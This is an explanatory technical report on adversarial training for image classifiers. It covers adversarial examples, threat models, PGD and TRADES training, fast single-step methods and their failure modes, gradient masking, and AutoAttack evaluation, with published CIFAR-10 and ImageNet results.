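# Adversarial training as a defence: what it costs in standard accuracy and what it leaves unsecured

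## What adversarial examples and adversarial training are

Adversarial training is a way of training machine-learning models so that small, deliberate changes to their inputs are less likely to make them fail. At each step, an algorithm alters the training inputs so that the current model does badly on them, and the model then learns from the altered versions. Most of the research, including the work that produced the standard definitions, concerns programs that recognise objects in photographs, though researchers have since applied the idea to language models. The method makes models harder to fool, but it usually also makes them somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and it does not protect against attacks on the data, the model file or the computers around the model.

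### Classifiers, losses and test sets

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. In this report, the input is nearly always a picture, which a computer stores as a list of numbers giving the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. The classifier contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a large neural network has many millions of them.

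Training means adjusting those parameters to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the model's output is on an example with a known label. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is close to zero when the model gives the right label a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The training program computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. It then changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss and repeats the process with the next batch of examples.

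A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers keep a test set of labelled examples that they don't use in training. Standard accuracy, which many papers call clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

Most of the numbers in this field come from three image datasets. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. ImageNet is much larger. The version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) document in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.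 The organisers keep the test labels secret, so papers generally report accuracy on the validation images.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

A network with high standard accuracy can still be fooled by very small changes to its input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it return a different label. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In their best-known pictures, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labels altered photographs as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

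They found that random noise harms a network far less than tailored changes of the same size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, while tailored changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread brought accuracy to zero. Many images altered to fool one network also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on a separate half of the data, so the weak spots were not just accidents of a single training run.

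Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, trace attacks on learned classifiers back to 2004, and they credit Biggio and colleagues alongside Szegedy's group for the 2013 results. They define an adversarial example by its purpose, as an input designed to force an error. The change to the input is usually small, but it does not have to be. For example, someone disguising a malicious program can rewrite as much of it as they like, as long as it still does its damage and gets past the detector.

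### A linear example

Arithmetic on a very simple classifier shows how invisible changes can add up. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results:

$$w\cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Suppose it returns "cat" when this score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. An attacker may change each input number by at most some small amount ε, and wants to push the score down. The best plan is to subtract ε wherever the weight is positive and add ε wherever the weight is negative. Each input number then lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight, and the total drop is

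$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input numbers. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The absolute values of the weights sum to 30.72, so the score can move by 0.031 × 30.72, or about 0.96 (slightly less if some pixels are already fully black or white and can't change by the full ε). This can move an image from a score of +0.5, clearly a cat, to −0.46, a dog. Each pixel value contributes at most about 0.0003 to the change, and few people would notice the difference in the image.

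If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.017. The attacker's changes therefore shift the score about 55 times as far (the square root of 3,072), and this ratio grows with the number of inputs.

This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), which also proposed it as the main reason deep networks are vulnerable. They argued that designers keep such networks close to linear because that makes training easier. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but it has held up less well since. The explanation requires the network to be roughly linear over the whole step from an image to its adversarial version. These networks are made of many linear pieces joined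 together, and experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that the step tends to cross many of them. The example is sound for linear classifiers and a useful picture for deep networks, but it does not establish why deep networks are vulnerable.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

The linear example assumes that the attacker can choose only from certain alterations, which form the perturbation set, written Δ. In that example, Δ contains every alteration that changes each value by at most ε, the perturbation budget, which is usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Other perturbation sets limit the overall distance between the original and altered images or the number of pixels that change, or allow small rotations and shifts. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the right choice depends on the application.

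The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

- **Goals.** Some attackers want any wrong label, others one label in particular. A malware author cares only about getting a malicious file through as harmless, and has no use for the opposite error.
- **Knowledge.** A white-box attacker has the model and all its parameters. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. White-box tests have become the most common kind because they allow the strongest attacks, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains. They also follow an old rule of cryptography: assume that your opponent knows how the system works.
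- **Capabilities.** Here belong the perturbation set and, often, a limit on computing effort. This part of the threat model also excludes a great deal. Carlini and colleagues list attackers who flip bits in the stored weights, tamper with the data pipeline or plant a backdoor in the model, and place all of them outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the threat model's perturbation set. Suppose a model classifies 8,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and an attacker finds permitted alterations that make it misclassify 3,500 of those. Its standard accuracy is 85% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. The measured figure is only an upper bound on the true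 robust accuracy, because an attack that fails on an image may have missed an alteration that works. This causes much of the difficulty in the field, and it is why researchers have settled on common tests such as AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

A robust accuracy figure is nearly meaningless without its threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, likewise notes that readers cannot compare attack success rates across different threat models. Even a clearly stated per-pixel limit is an artificial rule that few real attackers would respect. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the limit because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. But passing the test does not prove that a model is safe against an attacker who ignores the limit.

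### Two training objectives

Standard training looks for parameters that make the average loss on unaltered data as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(x, y; \theta)\big]$$

Here x is an input and y is its right label. D is the source of such pairs, for instance all the labelled photographs the model might be given. 𝔼 means the average over pairs drawn from D, which in practice becomes an average over the training set. θ stands for the parameters, L is the loss, and "min" with θ beneath it means choosing the θ that gives the smallest value.

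Adversarial training changes what goes inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

Here δ is an alteration added to the input, and "max" means taking the alteration in Δ that raises the loss most. The label y stays the same, on the assumption that no permitted alteration turns a cat into a dog.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this formula central to the subject in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They treated it as two nested problems, in which the inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. If the worst-case loss on an input is low enough, no alteration in Δ can change the model's answer, whichever attack someone uses. Computing the inner maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network, so trainers approximate it, most often with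 projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that increase the loss.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum is easy to compute, and it shows why the two objectives can lead to different models. The margin is the score in favour of the right label. The worst permitted alteration lowers it by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in the cat example. The following example compares two linear classifiers on one image, using invented figures, ε = 8/255 and a standard form of the loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)).

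| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the unaltered image | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Summed sizes of the weights | 30.72 | 5.00 |
| Standard loss | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Margin after the worst alteration | −0.06 | 0.34 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.73 | 0.54 |

A scores better on the standard objective and B on the adversarial one. Only B still gives the right label after the attack. Nothing in standard training discourages A, since its formula does not include the summed sizes of the weights.

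Both classifiers get the unaltered image right, however, so the example does not show that robustness must reduce accuracy. The formulas allow a model to have both. Changing nothing is always a permitted alteration, so the worst-case loss is never below the standard loss, and parameters that brought the worst-case loss close to zero would do the same for the standard loss. The conflict arises because real models do not reach a worst-case loss that low, and must give up some accuracy to gain robustness, or the reverse.

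### The first adversarial training

Szegedy's group had already tried training on adversarial examples. They mixed a continually refreshed pool of them into the MNIST training data. A small network trained this way misclassified under 1.2% of unaltered test digits, compared with about 1.3% for the best alternative they cite. But their search for each adversarial example was slow, so larger experiments were impractical.

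Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle with the fast gradient sign method, which applies the trick from the linear example to any network. It uses a single gradient calculation to find how the loss responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They proposed training on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on these altered inputs, generating new alterations as the model changed. On MNIST, with a large ε of 0.25, the attack fooled an ordinarily trained network on 89.4% of test images and an adversarially trained one on 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size gave almost no protection, with error rates under attack of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the experiment, so the improvement came from searching for alterations that raise the loss.

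Those early results showed no loss of standard accuracy. In Goodfellow's first comparison, adversarial training reduced the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, so it seemed to be an especially good way to enlarge a training set. Tsipras and colleagues later found that this benefit held mainly when training data were scarce. When they trained on full datasets, standard accuracy fell, and it fell further as ε increased.

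Anyone who has to train or judge a robust model therefore needs to know how much computing time and data adversarial training requires and, above all, how much it lowers standard accuracy. They also need to know why, because the reason determines how much of the loss a better method could recover. Finally, they need to know what the training protects against, because someone who has copied the model's weights or broken in with a stolen password doesn't need an adversarial example.

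## Training a robust model, step by step

Adversarial training is ordinary training with an attack placed inside the loop. The trainer first chooses a perturbation set Δ, for instance every alteration of at most 8/255 per pixel value. For each batch of labelled images, the training program then does the following:

1. Pick a random alteration from Δ for each image and add it.
2. Compute how the loss responds to each pixel value, and move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
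3. If a value is now further from the original than Δ allows, put it back at the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, leaving the model's parameters alone.
5. Update the parameters on the altered images, using the original labels.
6. Go on to the next batch and run the attack afresh, because the parameters have changed and old alterations may no longer fool the model.

The attack in steps 1 to 4 is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name is slightly confusing, since the attack climbs the loss (it descends on the loss with its sign reversed). One step of it is

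$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\Delta}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(x+\delta^{t}, y;\theta)\big)\Big)$$

Here δᵗ is the alteration after t steps and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ has one entry for each input number, and "sign" keeps only whether that entry is positive or negative, so every input number moves by exactly α. The projection Π returns the nearest point in Δ. With a per-pixel limit, it cuts each entry of δ back to the range from −ε to ε.

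### Two steps by hand

Suppose, for example, that a logistic model with two inputs computes the score z = 3x₁ − 2x₂. It gives "cat" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and predicts "cat" when the score is positive. For an input whose correct label is "cat", the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), and its gradient with respect to the inputs is −(1 − p) × (3, −2). The gradient's signs are therefore always (−, +), so the attack lowers the first input and raises the second.

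Let the input be (0.5, 0.6), with ε = 0.1, α = 0.08 and a random start of (0.05, −0.02).

| | Alteration δ | Altered input | Score | Probability of "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.60) | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.554 |
| Random start | (0.05, −0.02) | (0.55, 0.58) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.478 |
| After step 1 | (−0.03, 0.06) | (0.47, 0.66) | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.649 |
| After step 2 | (−0.10, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.70) | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.798 |

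The random start happened to help the model. The first step undid that. The second would have led to (−0.11, 0.14), which is outside Δ, so the projection cut it back to (−0.10, 0.10). The model now outputs "dog". The training program then updates the weights on this altered input. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change from (3, −2) to about (3.022, −1.962), and the loss on the altered input falls from 0.798 to 0.779.

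In this model, a single step of size ε from the unaltered input would have reached the same corner, because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere. In a deep network, the signs vary as the image changes, so one long step can miss alterations that several short steps would find.

### One step or many

The early experiments trained on single-step attacks because these required little compute. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied this method to ImageNet. Their network classified 74.5% of images correctly under a single-step attack with ε = 8/255, but a network trained in the same way classified only 3.0% correctly under a multi-step attack of the same size. They also tried training on multi-step attacks, found no benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

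Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work the following year, and the term "adversarial training" now usually refers to their method. On CIFAR-10, they used a random start and seven steps of 2/255, with ε = 8/255, to train a network with layers ten times as wide as the ordinary version's. The network reached 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. With standard training, the same network reached 95.2% standard accuracy.

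This might not have worked, because the loss around an image has many separate peaks and PGD climbs only one of them. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images, they found that the peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height. One run of PGD is therefore about as good as many, at least among attacks that rely on gradients, although the experiment can't rule out a rare, much higher peak. During training, the researchers run the attack only once per image in each batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

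Theory also only partly justifies the weight update. Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst alteration gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and training a deep network provides neither. The main evidence for the method is that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

Model size matters more in adversarial training than in standard training. Mądry's group found that a small network trained against PGD could end up giving every image the same label, even though the same network learned the task well from unaltered images. A trainer who sees this should try a larger network before looking for a bug in the attack code.

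The choice between one step and many also depends on ε. When ε is very small, the loss is close to linear over the allowed range, so one step finds nearly the same alteration as PGD and is a reasonable way to reduce computation. At larger ε, one step is not a safe substitute for PGD.

### What to put in each batch, and how large to make ε

Mądry's method trains only on altered images, which follows from the worst-case objective. Goodfellow's original version mixed in the ordinary loss. Kurakin and colleagues altered 16 images in each batch of 32 and gave the altered ones a weight of 0.3, and they report that this worked better on ImageNet than altering the whole batch. Their network's standard accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 78.4% to 77.6%. But it had almost no resistance to multi-step attacks, so the figure does not show that mixing preserves standard accuracy in a robust model. The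 argument for mixing is that the model still learns partly from unaltered images, which will make up most of its inputs in use.

To choose ε, the trainer should start from the application and ask how much an attacker could change an input without changing the right answer. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may move every pixel value by more than half of its range can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so an ε that large makes no sense. Even well below that point, a larger ε makes the task harder and usually lowers standard accuracy further.

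Kurakin's group found that training at one fixed ε gave robustness only at that ε, and they recommended drawing a random ε for each image. Mądry's group also trained at a fixed ε, but their models were equally or more accurate under weaker attacks. The results probably differ because Kurakin's group trained on single-step attacks, which at a given ε alter every image by the same distance, while PGD with a random start can also stop at points inside the limit. A fixed ε is therefore normally fine with PGD, but it gives little assurance of robustness to larger alterations. On MNIST, robust accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded the ε used in training.

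### TRADES, and the weight β

Mądry's objective has no setting for how much standard accuracy to give up, apart from ε itself. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a method called TRADES that adds one. They begin by splitting the robust error, which is one minus the robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{ordinary error} + \text{boundary error}$$

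The ordinary error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted alteration to push them across, changing the model's answer. A model with 85% standard accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has an ordinary error of 15% and a boundary error of 35%, which add up to a robust error of 50%.

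A training program cannot reduce these counts directly, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves a count exactly where it was and so gives no gradient. TRADES replaces each count with a smooth quantity and puts a weight β on the second:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(x, y;\theta) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, p_θ(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ, with zero meaning they are identical. Zhang's paper uses a cross-entropy loss for this term and writes the weight as 1/λ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out the version with KL and β.

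The attack inside TRADES thus looks for the alteration that changes the model's output most, whether or not the output was right. The second term does not involve the label, so it can also use unlabelled images. An attack that starts exactly at the unaltered image never moves, because the two lists are identical there, which puts the divergence at its minimum and makes the gradient zero. To avoid this, the published algorithm first adds a little random noise.

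A simple example shows what β does at its extremes. Inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width ε, labelled alternately "positive" and "negative". A classifier that follows the strips has an ordinary error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every input can be moved into a strip with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has ordinary and robust errors of 50%, since no alteration can change its answer. Zhang and colleagues show that TRADES approaches the first classifier as β goes to zero and the second as β grows without limit.

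Real data are kinder than that. These are their CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, at ε = 0.031 and under a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each point of standard accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%, so the right β depends heavily on how hard the task is.

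With a larger network, Zhang and colleagues reached 88.64% standard and 49.14% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6. They measured Mądry's model at 87.30% and 47.04% under the same kind of attack, so TRADES at β = 1 was better on both measures. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since later methods do much better and later tests use stronger attacks, but β is still the usual way to balance standard and robust accuracy.

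### A recipe in full

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe their CIFAR-10 training in enough detail for others to repeat it. They adapted most of it from an earlier method near the top of the public rankings.

- **Attack.** Ten PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start, with ε = 8/255. The steps add up to 20/255, which is enough to cross the permitted range from one side to the other.
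- **Objective.** TRADES with β = 5.
- **Labels.** Label smoothing of 0.1, which means that the model aims for a probability of roughly 0.9 on the right class, with the rest spread over the others, so it has less reason to become extremely confident.
- **Weight averaging.** The program keeps a running average of the parameters. At each update it takes 0.995 of the old average and 0.005 of the current parameters, and the average becomes the finished model.
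- **Optimiser.** Stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each update over into the next, and weight decay of 0.0005, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The learning rate follows a cyclic schedule with cosine annealing.
- **Batch and learning rate.** Batches of 1,024 images and a learning rate of 0.3 for datasets of up to 10 million images. Above that, batches of 2,048, with a rate of 0.2 up to 200 million images and 0.1 at 300 million.
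- **Data and model.** Images from generative models, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones in most of the final runs. The classifiers are WideResNets, a common family of wide image networks.

The best model trained in this way had 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Much of that accuracy came from the model's size and its 500 million training samples, so someone who uses the same settings with only the 50,000 original images should expect considerably lower accuracy.

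### What the attack costs

Bartoldson and colleagues count one of these training iterations as taking nine times as much compute as a regular one. They measure compute in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on a batch. Computing gradients for all the parameters takes about as much compute as two more forward passes, so a regular iteration takes about three.

Each PGD step takes a forward pass and a gradient for the image alone, at about one unit of compute each, so ten steps take 20 units. The TRADES attack also compares against the output on the unaltered images, which takes another forward pass. The final loss takes two forward passes, one on the altered images and one on the unaltered images, and the parameter update through both takes four units. The total is 27 units, nine times the three units for standard training. Using fewer attack steps would reduce this factor, and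 reusing the output on the unaltered images would save one unit. The factor covers only a single iteration, and a robust model may also need to be larger and train on more data.

Several methods try to avoid this expense. "Free" adversarial training, by Shafahi and colleagues, uses one gradient calculation to update both the alteration and the parameters, and repeats each batch several times so that the alteration has time to develop. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to the single-step attack, but started it from a random point. An epoch (one pass through the training data) then costs about as much as two epochs of standard training. They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using the same techniques for fast training throughout and testing with a 50-step PGD attack:

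| Training attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the unaltered image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free", eight repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

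Wong and colleagues describe their method as just as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the figure Mądry's group had published, but in Wong and colleagues' own faster runs, PGD was 4.6 points more robust than the best single-step model. Single-step training suits quick experiments. For a model that someone intends to deploy, an extra hour of training on a dataset this small is easy to justify, but PGD is harder to justify when the run would take weeks.

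### Sudden collapse of single-step training

The two zeros in the table result from what Wong's group named catastrophic overfitting. The model learns to resist the alterations that the single step produces but loses its resistance to everything else in the perturbation set. This failure does not show up in standard accuracy, which is 85.18% and 86.05% for the two affected models, among the highest figures in the table.

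A random start makes collapse less likely but does not prevent it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it only delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. It also helps less at larger budgets. With ε = 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 22.24% robust accuracy for single-step training with a random start, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD.

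Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong's group thought it gave the model a more varied set of alterations to learn from. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* offers a simpler explanation: starting from a random point makes the final alteration shorter on average, and the linear approximation behind a single step is more accurate over short distances. The collapse at a step size of 16/255 fits both explanations. It fits the variety explanation because a step that large always ends on the edge of the permitted range, so the alterations vary less.

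*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) emphasises recovery instead. In its experiment, ordinary fast training collapsed after around 15,000 batches. A version with no random start, which switched to PGD for a few batches whenever it collapsed, lost its robustness several times but regained it each time. Random starts are therefore not essential, which counts against explanations that credit them alone.

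The practical advice is the same under every explanation. Anyone using single-step training should regularly run a short PGD attack on some images and watch for a sudden drop in accuracy. Stopping early preserves some robustness but lowers standard accuracy, because the model has not finished learning. When Wong's group stopped early in training that started from the unaltered image, they got 38.86% robust accuracy but only 71.14% standard accuracy. Switching to PGD, temporarily or permanently, is usually better.

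### Label leaking and robust overfitting

Label leaking is another fault of single-step attacks. It shows up as higher accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones, which is impossible under a proper worst-case attack. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model with the fast gradient sign method and tested it with the same attack. The model correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images and 88.7% of attacked ones at ε = 8/255.

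The single-step attack uses the true label to decide which way to move each pixel, and the resulting pattern is so simple and regular that the model can learn to read the label from it. Keeping the true label out of the attack prevents this. Kurakin's group pushed images towards the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, and accuracy under that attack was 73.4%, below the 77.3% on unaltered images, as it should be. Leaking also vanished with multi-step attacks, presumably because their alterations are more varied.

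Multi-step training, including PGD training, has a different problem called robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter examined in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). The loss on attacked training images keeps falling, but robust accuracy on images outside the training set peaks and then declines. This decline is gradual, unlike the collapse seen in single-step training. A trainer who looks only at the training loss, or only at standard accuracy, can miss it and keep a final model that is less robust than one from earlier in the same run.

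To find the most robust version of the model, developers can set aside some labelled images, attack them with PGD after each epoch, and keep the version that classifies the most of them correctly. These images should be separate from the test images, because choosing the best of a hundred versions by their test results would overstate the model's final robust accuracy.

### Fine-tuning only some of the parameters

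Many trainers now start from a model that someone else has trained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own task. They can use adversarial training for this, but its memory use becomes a problem with large models. LoRA, a common way to save memory, freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices instead. In adversarial training, this tends to produce less robust models than updating all the parameters.

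Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, update a small part of the original parameters. They first run one epoch of adversarial training and add up the size of each parameter's gradient. They then go back to the original model, select the top 5% of the parameters in its main layers, and train only those. On CIFAR-10, with an image model called ViT-B, ε = 8/255 and AutoAttack as the test, the results were:

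| Method | Parameters updated | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Peak memory | Hours for 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 96.26% | 0.00% | | |
| All parameters | 100% | 85.04% | 41.16% | 6.55 GiB | 4.86 |
| LoRA | 5.5% | 79.51% | 38.63% | 6.13 GiB | 7.08 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 3.6% | 82.55% | 41.61% | 5.58 GiB | 4.84 |

The choice of parameters matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues instead ranked them by their gradients on unaltered images, standard accuracy was only 54.33%, and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 44.41% to 25.36%. The original selection is also imperfect, since by the tenth epoch of sparse training a new ranking shared only about 56% of its parameters with the first. They have not tested whether selecting parameters again during training would help.

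Sparse fine-tuning saves memory (about 15% here) but almost no time, because the program still runs the full attack and computes every gradient before discarding most of them. Its standard accuracy is also 2.5 points lower than when all parameters are updated. Wang's group attribute its small gain in robust accuracy to a reduction in robust overfitting, but the gain did not appear on the other two transformer models they tried, ViT-S and Swin-B. On those models, sparse fine-tuning was 2.1 and 2.7 points less robust than full training under AutoAttack, and its standard accuracy was nearly 5 points lower on each. It is a sensible choice when full training does not fit on the available hardware and LoRA is the alternative, but there is little reason yet to prefer it when memory is sufficient.

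## Testing whether the robustness is real

Unlike standard accuracy, which is a count of right answers, a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because nobody can try every permitted alteration. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up or down by as many as eight brightness steps. That gives 17 choices per value, and the total number of permitted alterations has about 3,780 digits. A tester can only search among them with an attack, so a better attack can lower a published robust accuracy years later. Calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, and no known method solves such problems quickly for large networks.

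### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they fail when the gradient is missing or misleading, a problem researchers call gradient masking. The model may be as easy to fool as before, but the usual test no longer shows it.

The logistic model from the PGD example, with the score 3x₁ − 2x₂, shows how this can happen. Multiplying both weights by 1,000 doesn't change any of the model's answers, because the score keeps its sign. But the score at (0.5, 0.6) rises from 0.3 to 300, and the probability p of "cat" is so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1. The gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which becomes zero, so PGD never moves. The altered input (0.4, 0.7) still makes the model answer "dog", but a tester who relied on PGD would record the image as robust.

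In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The causes were steps with no useful gradient, randomness in the network or its input, and chains of calculation so long that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

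An attacker can get around each of these. If a step has no gradient, the attacker can run the defence unchanged but calculate the gradient as if that step were a similar, smooth one. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. With such methods, Athalye and his co-authors broke six of the seven defences completely: four ended at 0% accuracy and the others at 5% and 9%. (These figures are for the defences alone, though some could also be combined with adversarial training.) They partly broke the seventh, leaving 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry's model kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, in line with the original claims, and a variant that takes less computation to train kept 15% at ε = 0.015.

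Adversarial training held up well under this testing, but it can also produce masked gradients. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained an MNIST model against three kinds of alteration at once, and the model learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. A slight change to a black pixel then has no effect on the output, so the gradient there is zero, although a larger change would affect it. The model seemed to resist gradient-based attacks of all three kinds, but attacks that do not use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

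### AutoAttack

Designing a separate test for every new defence takes time and skill, and researchers testing their own defences often do it badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore put together AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It consists of four attacks:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best point found so far.
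- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, which compares the score of the right class with that of a chosen wrong class and divides by the spread among the highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this loss unchanged. The attack tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer, and it succeeds if that alteration is within ε.
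- Square Attack uses only the model's output scores. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of five CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031.

| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Previously reported |
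|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| TRADES | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |

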